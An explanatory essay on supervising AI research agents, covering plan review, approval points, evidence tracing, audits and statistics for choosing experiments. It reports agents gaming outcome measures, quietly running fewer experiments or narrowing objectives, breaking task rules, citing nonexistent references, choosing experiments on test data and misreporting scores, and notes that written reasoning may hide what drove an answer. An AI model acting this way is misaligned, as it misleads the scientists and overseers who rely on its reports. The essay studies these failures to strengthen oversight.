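Outcome supervision means judging or training a system by its results, while process supervision means judging whether each step was sensible. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation working on AI tools for reasoning, argued for supervising process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because its parts were well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan, so they did not need to see similar telescopes succeed first.

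Ought gives two reasons for supervising the process rather than the outcome. For long tasks, outcome data is expensive or impossible to collect. And a system trained on outcomes will eventually game the measure if that is easier than doing the job. For example, an agent rewarded for bright wells might find an additive that glows instead of a recipe that makes more protein.

To supervise process, someone has to divide a long task into short steps that each make sense alone. Ought's example is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The steps include searching for studies, checking whether each one is relevant and well designed, discarding those that fail and combining the rest. A reader can check any of these steps without knowing whether iron helps. Ought expects most real systems to mix the two kinds of supervision, and warns of a pull towards outcomes, since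 training a whole system on its final score nearly always improves that score. (*Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that a newer name for the idea is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".)

The main objection is that sound steps can lead to a false claim. Nobody understands a diseased kidney as well as engineers understand a telescope's modules. In the invented case of the enzyme E7, an agent could read every paper correctly, analyse the data without error and plan a well-controlled experiment. The drug could still fail because other enzymes take over, and no review of the agent's work would reveal this.

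Judging by outcomes has a similar weakness, though. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found that scientific agents could restore a malfunctioning system's behaviour without identifying what had gone wrong. Someone who saw only the repaired system might wrongly assume the agent had found the cause. So the agent's steps are worth examining even after the result comes in.

### Checks before the robot moves

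A bad step does the least damage if it is caught before it uses up samples. Ginkgo's validation software caught bad steps with fixed rules. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, adds a review by a language model. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and agents then work out the amounts, arrange the vials and write the steps for a liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026, *AutoLabs*).

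Another agent reviews the plan before the scientist sees it. A guided review follows a checklist of common errors, such as inconsistent units or missing delays. An unguided review looks for any mistake and can repeat up to five times. Conventional code then translates the plan into the robot's file format, and a person checks it before the robot runs.

The team tested 20 versions of AutoLabs, ten times each, on five experiments for which they had written the correct procedure themselves. Guided reviews improved the list of steps. Unguided reviews were better at fixing the amounts, reducing the error by 37% in the simplest version and by more than half in the others, but they also inserted unnecessary steps for adding water. The agents ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, so the error rates are probably out of date.

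The findings about people may last longer. Three data scientists and software engineers who knew little chemistry answered AutoLabs' questions but were told not to correct its mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, AutoLabs produced less accurate plans with their help than when it got only a standard reply telling it to use its best judgement. On most of the experiments, its plans were better than in both of those cases when a systems engineer who knew the robot well helped it. But the engineer didn't notice that AutoLabs had left out stirring commands in one experiment and put caps on the wrong plates in another.

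In one plan, AutoLabs left density out of its calculations and flagged the omission in a table. The engineer had it redo the calculations, but thought a non-expert might have missed the warning. Such a warning is useful only to someone who knows why density matters. The study included only one expert, so it can't show how typical these successes and oversights are.

All five of the expert's plans ran in a simulation, but the team ran only the two simplest on the physical robot. The test also measured only how closely a plan matched the expert's version, so it could not show whether an experiment was worth doing. In *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Panapitiya said the team divided the work among several agents because the language model tends to lose track of its instructions as a conversation grows.

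The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* reports that automated chemistry systems still need frequent human intervention despite claims of autonomy. One unsolved problem is how to turn vague instructions like "heat gently" into precise commands and detect hazardous commands before the hardware runs them.

### What should need a signature?

In the biotechnology magazine GEN, Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, recommends a default rule for agents: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." People would set the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks and interpret the results, while AI handled routine execution. GEN reports no test of this advice.

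Carl and Zochi, two commercial research assistants for computer science, use fixed approval points. According to *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), human experts must verify the work before experiments begin, before the write-up and again after it.

A written rule is weaker than a software barrier because an agent may not follow it. The rule can also have gaps. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested agents on open research problems and found that, without authorisation, they ran fewer experiments than required, made an easier comparison or narrowed the objective. An agent that quietly drops a control takes no action outside the protocol, so Cong's rule, read literally, would not stop it. Ginkgo's software would have stopped it, because the software rejected plates with too few controls.

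How much each approval covers also matters. If a scientist needs 15 minutes to review the design of one plate, reviewing all 480 plates in the Ginkgo study would take 120 hours, or three working weeks spread over six months, which a laboratory could manage. Reviewing the 29,527 recipes at one minute each would take about 12 working weeks, and few people would still be paying attention by the end. A scientist who approves a plate accepts its controls, repeats and general idea, and trusts the agent with the individual recipes.

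### Tracing a claim to its evidence

Many agents keep a notebook as they work. GPT-5's entries at Ginkgo alerted people to the large variation between copies of a recipe. But a notebook contains the agent's interpretation, so an overseer also needs the raw readings and the code. In Google's robot study, even a well-kept notebook would have recorded the agent's wrong diagnosis of poor mixing.

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes an experimental Google prototype of the same name, which attempts to build such links into a research agent. The agent reads up to 100 papers on a topic and takes its references from a scholarly database instead of the model's memory. As it tries out solutions, it stores the raw scores in a read-only record. When it drafts a paper, it tags each factual claim with a particular source, such as a line in a log. A program called the Claim Verifier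 then compares every claim with its source, and the system rewords claims that the source doesn't fully support.

The underlying paper, *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), compares the system with four others. Each system wrote 15 papers across five computing problems, such as how to spread work across graphics processors. An audit then re-ran the submitted code to check its scores, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched for every reference in academic databases and compared the method described in each paper with its code. The score check covers only 12 papers per system because scores on one problem depend on the hardware.

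| System | Reported score reproduced | Code broke the task's rules | References that don't exist | Described method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
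| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

These are large differences, but the team that built Science One also designed the audit and adapted the other systems to the tasks. AI Scientist-v2 suited the tasks so poorly that Meng and colleagues advise leaving it out of the comparisons on rule-breaking and described methods. Language models judged both checks and can miss problems. The code for one DeepScientist paper used the same trick that had counted as a violation for AI-Researcher, but it passed because only two of five AI judges flagged it.

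In Science One's one failure, its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that used no language model. The Claim Verifier did not catch the mismatch. Google's announcement gives "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of how the other systems exaggerated, although in the paper the example comes from Science One.

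The systems' programs performed about equally well, and most systems' best attempts matched or beat human experts on most of the tasks. A program's performance was therefore little indication of whether the accompanying paper was accurate. Traceable papers weren't necessarily good either. An AI reviewer accepted only six of Science One's 15 papers, and gave three papers on the same problem overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. The rejected papers tended to contain vague exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which the Claim Verifier cannot compare with a number in a log.

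### The attempts that nobody reports

Links between claims and evidence cover only the claims an agent chose to make. Suppose an agent analyses pure noise in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent could then report only a significant result, backed by real data, working code and numbers that reproduce. A reader would need a log of the other 19 attempts to see that the finding means very little.

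Luo and colleagues looked for this kind of selection in Agent Laboratory and in an earlier test of AI Scientist-v2. They invented a task about sequences of coloured shapes so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. Both systems favoured experiments that scored well on the test data, even when results on the training or validation data were weak. Researchers set test data aside to get an unbiased final score, so using it to choose experiments defeats its purpose. Both systems also sometimes used their own synthetic data, or only part of the data provided, without saying so in their papers.

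Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for flaws like these. With only the finished paper, it classified 51% of cases correctly, about as well as a coin toss. With the logs and code as well, it classified 74% correctly, a substantial improvement that still left about a quarter of cases wrong. The researchers recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research.

Selection can also happen without any preference for good results. Meng and colleagues investigated the seven AI Scientist-v2 papers whose scores did not reproduce, and the logs showed that four reported a score from a different version of the program than the one submitted. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted code scored 22.79. But another of the four reported a score that was too low, which suggests that the system sometimes just mixed up which score belonged to which program.

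A log can't show that work is missing unless someone compares it with the original plan. In an example from *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check whether its experiments were finished, but based the program on an incomplete schedule. The program reported that every run was complete when four were missing. Claude kept trusting the program in later reviews, so its repeated checks did not find the missing runs.

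### Where the trail ends

In computing research, an auditor can rerun the submitted code and check whether it reproduces the score. Rerunning the analysis code from a wet-lab study repeats only the analysis. The auditor can trace the result back to a file from an instrument, but that file often doesn't show what happened in the sample before the measurement.

A paper might claim that one recipe makes more protein than another. An auditor could trace that claim to an average, then to a script, and then to the brightness of particular wells. Every link could be intact even if someone had contaminated the reagents. The auditor would have confirmed that the instrument produced those readings, but the readings would come from the wrong mixture.

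Detailed records can still help find such a fault. The log contains a clue if all the odd results come from one batch of a reagent, or if wells that should be dark are glowing. But contamination that affects every well equally may leave no pattern. A bad assay can be just as hard to spot because its readings may be consistent and correctly recorded. Without the controls that people ran in Google's myoglobin tests, a perfect record of the remaining measurements would have supported the false lead.

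In the A-Lab dispute, outsiders found the poor fits from the published diffraction plots alone, but even the original data were not enough to determine whether the robots had made four of the compounds.

### More records than people can read

Complete records are long, and agents produce them quickly. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) wrote more than 166 machine-learning papers in about 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. A scientist who spent a working day reviewing each one would need eight months.

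In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) present visual displays to help people decide where to look. They applied the displays to the first 103 FARS papers and their AI-written reviews. One display shows which criticisms tend to occur together, and another shows how criticisms change over time. Poor comparisons with existing methods and weak statistics, for example, were more common in low-scoring papers. A scientist could use these patterns to fix a fault in FARS itself instead of finding it again in each paper.

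The display meant to pick out papers for human attention is less convincing. It plots "novelty" against "impact", but novelty measures how rare a paper's keywords are among the 103 papers, and impact is the paper's score from the AI reviewer. A fluent paper with fabricated data could score well on both, and a person might never see a sound paper that the reviewer misunderstood. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound. They say that AIMC does not validate claims, and domain experts have not yet evaluated it.

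Audits can also check whether the people in charge still understand the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment, and question the people responsible at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those being questioned could use AI to find documents but not to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until somebody could.

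Auditors would not need to examine everything to detect a widespread problem. If a fraction f of projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 of them would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues support their concern with data from open-source AI projects. In early 2024, AI agents were not yet common. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before but giving each line less attention.

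No company has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues think a lack of qualified auditors could make them hard to extend beyond the leading AI companies. In a wet lab, an audit could reveal that nobody knows why an agent chose a certain control, but not that a claim is false, because a team can thoroughly understand an experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### How much does an agent's reasoning reveal?

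Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which can expose problems that a correct answer hides. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined records of agents' work and found that, on tasks that involved testing hypotheses, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief because the evidence had refuted it in only 26%.

But an agent's written reasoning may leave out what actually led to its answer, and the agent could have produced a tidy explanation afterwards. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the British government's AI Security Institute, found in tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Overseers who rely on written reasoning should not assume that it will stay as informative in newer models.

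Some weaknesses are visible in the experimental plan. The agents in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* usually had access to evidence that could distinguish between the possible causes, and most of their experimental sessions produced it. Once told what each cause predicted, they could also pick out the decisive observation from a full record. But they could not work out those predictions themselves. These tests do not show how often the same thing happens in real biology. Still, even if the agent's reasoning is hidden, a scientist reviewing a plan can see whether it states what each explanation predicts, and can ask for the predictions before the laboratory spends three weeks on the experiment.

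## Which claims should get the scarce experiments?

Reviewing plans removes the bad ones before they use laboratory time, but usually leaves more good plans than a laboratory can run. *Scaling Science* (2026) addresses which experimental information is worth acquiring next and how much to invest in getting it. One test per claim may not be enough, because a claim that passes a single test can still be more likely false than true.

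### Why most positive results can be false

Suppose an agent makes 500 claims, 2% of them true, and a laboratory tests them all. The test detects a true claim 80% of the time and wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of the false ones. Of the 10 true claims, 8 test positive. So do about 24.5 of the 490 false ones. Only 8 of the 32.5 positives are true, or about 25%. In general,

share of positives that are true = pW / (pW + a(1 − p))

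where p is the share of claims that are true, W is the chance of detecting a true one and a is the false-positive rate. The numbers are illustrative, but the formula is equivalent to one that Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied to medical research.

When most claims are false, far fewer than 95% of positives may be true, even with a false-positive rate of 5%. It is easy to assume the figure is 95% by ignoring p, the probability that a claim is true before it is tested. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) identifies this mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy and argues that generative AI mass-produces it.

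The calculation is simpler in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by W/a, which is 16 here. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) calls this ratio "leverage" and gives rough values of p for several kinds of research. The last column below shows the result of applying a leverage of 16 to each value.

| Kind of claim | Share true before the test | Share of positives that are true |
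|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial with encouraging earlier trials | 30% | 87% |
| Exploratory social psychology | 5–15% | 46–74% |
| The 500 claims above | 2% | 25% |
| Scan of the whole genome | 0.001% | 0.016% |

These values of p describe the claims people choose to test, not every claim they could have made. An agent that screens its ideas well therefore makes each experiment more useful. If screening raised p from 2% to 10%, 64% of the positive results would be true.

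A laboratory can also demand a stronger result. Geneticists count a variant as linked to a trait only if the false-positive rate is below 5 in 100 million. With that threshold and the same W, more than 99% of the positives in the last row would be true. But a stricter threshold lowers W unless the experiment gets bigger, and most wet labs can't enlarge their experiments enough to compensate.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes software that adjusts the significance threshold as an agent's hypotheses arrive, to limit the share of false discoveries. In its example, on a small machine-learning problem, a result with a p-value of 0.048 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but fails the adjusted one of 0.00247. The software also keeps the validation data from the agent, because adjusting the threshold can't fix a p-value that is already biased.

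Bias can produce more false positives than chance does. Ioannidis adds a term u for the share of would-be negative results that people report as positive, for instance after trying several analyses. If u is 10%, the false-positive rate in the example rises from 5% to 14.5%, and only about 10% of the positives are true.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but objected that Ioannidis's model makes even good studies look like weak evidence. The formula above has a related limitation, because it counts every positive the same, whether the result barely passed the threshold or was overwhelming. Someone with the actual measurements should use them instead of the average for all positives.

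### When a second test is not independent

Retesting the positives takes far fewer experiments than the first round. In the example, it adds 32.5 experiments to the original 500. About 6.4 of the 8 true claims retested pass again, but only about 1.2 of the 24.5 false ones do, so 84% of the claims that pass twice are true. However, the two tests together miss 36% of all the true claims.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the general case, assuming that the studies are independent, identical and free of bias. They warned that looser supporting evidence often amounts to "pseudo" replication. They also cited a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

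Laboratory errors often recur, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose half of the 24.5 false positives come from a fault that affects every repeat, such as a contaminated reagent. All of those pass the second test, along with 5% of the rest. About 33% of the claims that pass twice are then true, instead of 84%. A third identical test would lower that share to 29%, because each repeat misses some true claims and removes hardly any of the recurring errors.

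Controls, rather than repeats, revealed that Google's myoglobin lead was false. So when a laboratory can run only two tests of a claim, it is usually better if the second would fail for different reasons than the first.

### Expected information gain

A laboratory can compare experiments by how much it expects to learn from each. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment should bring. For a claim with probability p of being true, the uncertainty in bits is

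H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, where nobody has any idea, and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment x is

EIG(x) = H(now) − average H(after x)

where the average covers the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose an overseer gives a 50% chance to the invented claim that blocking the enzyme E7 reduces scarring in diseased kidneys. One experiment would test a drug that blocks E7 on kidney tissue that is already scarred. The result would be positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The overseer's estimate would therefore move to 80% after a positive result or 20% after a negative one. Either way, the uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits.

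The other experiment measures E7 in more patients. High levels would turn up 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. High E7, the likely result, would raise the overseer's confidence in the claim only from 50% to 51%. Low E7 would lower it to 33%, but has only a 7.5% chance of occurring. The expected information gain is less than 0.01 bits, about a fortieth of that from the first experiment, and the number of patients hardly affects it.

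Expected information gain is higher for claims whose truth is in doubt. The test from the earlier example, with 80% detection and 5% false positives, yields 0.48 bits on a claim with a 50% chance of being true but only 0.05 bits on one with a 2% chance. The measure leaves out how much the answer matters, so the 2% claim could still be the one worth testing if it would lead to a cure.

### Can models supply the probabilities?

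The calculation requires probabilities, and an AI agent is an obvious source of them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with EDB-Bio, a benchmark published in October 2026. Most of the team work at Edison Scientific, which makes Kosmos.

EDB-Bio has 96,000 training hypotheses and separate test sets, all from published data in three areas of biology. Each hypothesis is about whether a drug changes the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line, whether a cancer cell line depends on a gene, or whether a genetic variant influences a trait. For each one, a model gets up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the direct test supports the hypothesis. By design, half of the hypotheses are true.

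The researchers measured ranking and calibration separately. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

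| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability in text | 0.773 | 0.193 |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.820 | 0.177 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses well above chance, but their probabilities were usually too low and were no better than always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues made Ibis0 by training a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, on the benchmark's own data with a reward for accurate probabilities.

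The comparison is slightly unfair to the general models because half the benchmark's claims are true by design. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data show a significant effect, so low probabilities would often be sensible outside the benchmark. Telling models to assume that each claim had a 50% chance of being true modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking the claims.

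Simple rescaling worked better. The researchers used known outcomes from the same area to fit a two-parameter correction to each model's probabilities, and Claude Opus 5's Brier score fell to 0.200. The Ibis0 classifier was still ahead, at 0.171 after the same correction. A laboratory with good records of past predictions and results could therefore fix much of the problem without training a model, but one starting on a new assay would not have those records.

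The models also tended to change their probabilities by more than each new piece of evidence justified. The untrained Qwen3 model's adjustments were about eight times too large when it answered without reasoning first. Part of this apparent overreaction comes from random variation in the models' answers, but the overreaction is still a reason for caution about an agent that abandons a hypothesis after one bad result.

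### What "2.5 times as efficient" means

Igoe and colleagues then had models choose experiments. Each model saw a hypothesis and 16 experiments with hidden results, picked one, saw its result and picked again. The simpler approach was to ask a model which result would most change its belief. The other calculated the expected information gain of every candidate experiment, using the Ibis0 classifier's probabilities and a second model to generate possible results.

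The first experiment chosen by calculation reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, 2.5 times the 0.062 bits from the best model that picked an experiment without the calculation. Random choice reduced it by 0.023 bits. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it picked without the calculation, so training it to give good probabilities helped only when combined with the explicit calculation.

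The advantage is probably smaller than it sounds. The researchers measured every method's gain by the change in the Ibis0 classifier's belief, and the winning method chose experiments to change that same belief. On the drug data, the winning method was statistically tied with the best general models. Over a sequence of experiments, it reached a given level of belief in the truth with 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice, but was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. It also treated all experiments as needing the same resources, which would be a serious omission in a laboratory where one takes a day and another takes three months.

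Ibis0 also transferred poorly to new areas of biology. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of it on two areas and tested each version on the third. These versions kept 70% of the full model's improvement in Brier score over the untrained model on the drug data, 46% on gene dependency and 26% on genetic variants. Their scores were 0.254, 0.234 and 0.299, so only the version tested on gene dependency beat the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The versions kept some of the full model's calibration, perhaps because half the hypotheses were true in every area, but almost none of its improved ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

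In *SciPredict*, models' confidence was also a poor guide to which predictions were right. Together, these results suggest that a laboratory should check an agent's stated probabilities against results from its own field before using them to calculate information gain.

### Agents interpret better than they choose

EDB-Bio gives models a tidy list of experiments, but a scientist usually has to decide what to do next from a folder of messy records. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from such situations in drug discovery and genomics. The agent gets the records that existed when a real laboratory made a decision, but not the decision or the laboratory's interpretation. The researchers grade its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

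GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, a tie given the small number of tasks. Grok 4.7, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 18% and 30%. These scores cover the whole task, including interpreting earlier results, which the agents were better at. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% for criteria that required identifying something and 21% for those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

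In one task, a compound that kills cells also strongly activates the NF-κB signalling pathway, but no experiment has tested whether the pathway causes the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When the researchers added the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", GPT-6 Astra ranked the test first, and its score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

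Reilly and colleagues tried one-sentence hints on five key decisions that every agent had got wrong, and GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That is plausible, although they ran each hint only once, and the hints came from people who knew the answer. An overseer could reuse the hint about causes and bystanders in almost any project, but to give a hint about a particular graph, they would need to know that the graph matters.

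LabBench measures agreement with one laboratory's decision, though another choice might have worked as well or better. The team also reworked tasks that an AI solver completed easily, which lowers scores, and its company, Gamow Labs, wants to sell tasks of this kind. These problems are less likely to explain the gap between interpreting and choosing, since it appears within the same tasks. For now, an agent looks more useful for proposing candidate experiments than for deciding which to run next.

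### Do agents learn from the results?

Choosing experiments well also means using earlier results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, found no sign that LLM agents did this, and classical statistical methods outperformed them. The agents performed just as well when the researchers randomly swapped the outcomes of past experiments, so the agents must have been relying on what they already knew.

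*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reached the opposite conclusion with a newer model. The team, from the company Owkin, used existing images of human cells in which scientists had switched off about 8,000 genes, one at a time. The agent had to find genes that affect a particular feature of the cells. It chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds, and software looked up the results. The team tested eight ways of choosing genes on each of ten cell features and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 800 runs.

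| How the genes were chosen | Average hits in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| At random | 11.0 |
| Statistical method | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with real results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with real results, more detail and a list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

The shuffled results are the important control because they gave the agent as much to read and as many hits as the real results. The gain disappeared when the results were shuffled, so the agent must have been using information about which genes were hits. Typically, it found one member of a group of proteins that work together and then tested the others. The software helped by listing the most common prefixes among the hits' names, which often identify gene families.

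The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from feedback, finding 21.8 hits with it and 20.1 without. About 45% of the genes it proposed when given results were real but missing from the list it had to choose from, and the software replaced them with random ones. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 9%. These replacements may explain part of the disagreement with Gupta and colleagues, who mostly used earlier or open models, but newer models also differ in many other ways.

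False feedback can be worse than none. On the three cell features with the fewest genes to find, the agent found 26–41% fewer hits with shuffled results than with no results, as it pursued gene families that had only appeared to work. A real laboratory's errors are rarely this bad. But the replayed results were the same every time, and Wainrib and colleagues say it is still an open question how well such learning works when feedback is noisy or delayed.

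A model trained specifically to choose experiments does better still. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues at Genentech (2026) collected 1,389 past gene-editing screens, in which laboratories switch genes on or off and look for an effect. They trained a model on most of them and tested it on 20 later ones. An LLM chose the genes for the first three rounds, when there were few results to learn from, and the trained model chose them for the other seven. The combination found 27.7% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes, 5.67 times as many as random choice, and beat every LLM used alone. Unlike Ibis0's ranking ability, the trained model's strategy carried over to kinds of screen that were absent from its training.

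All these campaigns had a thousand tests and replayed old data, so they don't show that an agent could learn much from five slow experiments a month.

### Promise, refutation, cost and chance

In the gene studies, experiments are chosen for their chance of a hit. There are other reasons to test a claim, and researchers have tried choosing experiments for some of those reasons much less often.

| Reason to test a claim | What goes first | Has anyone tried it with AI research agents? |
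|---|---|---|
| Promise | The claim most likely to work | Yes, in replays of old data and in real laboratories |
| Power to refute | The experiment that best separates rival explanations | In simulations and on existing data |
| Cost of being wrong | The claim whose failure would do the most harm | Not in these selection studies, which count hits or information |
| Random sampling | Any claim, with equal chance | Mainly as a baseline for other methods |

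Testing the most promising claims first has the longest record. Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported in *BioDiscoveryAgent* that an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 21% better at finding relevant genes than standard statistical methods. This approach makes sense when a laboratory needs a few working candidates and can accept missing the rest. But it makes the agent look better than it is, because the lowest-ranked claims go untested.

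Trying to refute a claim works better for explanations than for candidates. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that keeps several rival hypotheses and chooses experiments for which they predict different results. It recovered the hidden rules of simulated chemical and genetic systems with fewer experiments than earlier methods. The simulators leave out much of the noise, failures and cost of a physical laboratory, and the method can't help if all the hypotheses are wrong.

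Some claims can be refuted without laboratory work, so checking claims against existing data first leaves the scarce experiments for those the data can't refute. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checked three hypotheses from Kosmos about how cells respond to radiation, comparing each with what chance or a generic signal would produce. Two failed, including one based on a correlation that Kosmos had presented as an interesting discovery, although the data were indistinguishable from noise.

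A claim that ranks lower on information gain can still deserve testing first if being wrong about it would do more damage. Suppose one claim has a 50% chance of being true and would waste two weeks if false, while another has a 90% chance and would waste a year's work if false. An exact test of the first would yield 1 bit of information, and an exact test of the second only 0.47. But acting on the first without a test would waste one week on average, and acting on the second would waste more than five. Igoe and colleagues name cost-aware selection as a natural next step for their method. Somebody would still have to estimate the losses, which for a claim about a drug's safety include harm to patients.

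Testing a random sample of claims gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent is wrong, which choosing claims for other reasons cannot do. It is a poor way to find hits, however. If 2% of an agent's claims are true, a random 30 will include no true ones about 55% of the time. Random sampling works best on a group of claims that people are inclined to trust. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure of each of several hundred claims, and a laboratory tests 20 of them at random with an exact test. If the agent's confidence is justified, there is only about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer will hold up, so a result that low would be good evidence of overconfidence. At five tests a month, the 20 tests would take four months.

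In a model of peer review by You and colleagues, checks are random, and authors put less effort into getting things right as the chance of a check falls. When that chance is low enough, authors do best by working only on appearances. An AI agent would respond this way only if its training or instructions rewarded it for passing checks. Random checks would give a useful estimate of its error rate either way.

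The closest published wet-lab case is the unselected first round of Google's aptamer study, in which every new thrombin design failed. Testing only the reworked versions of published binders would have made the agents look much better.
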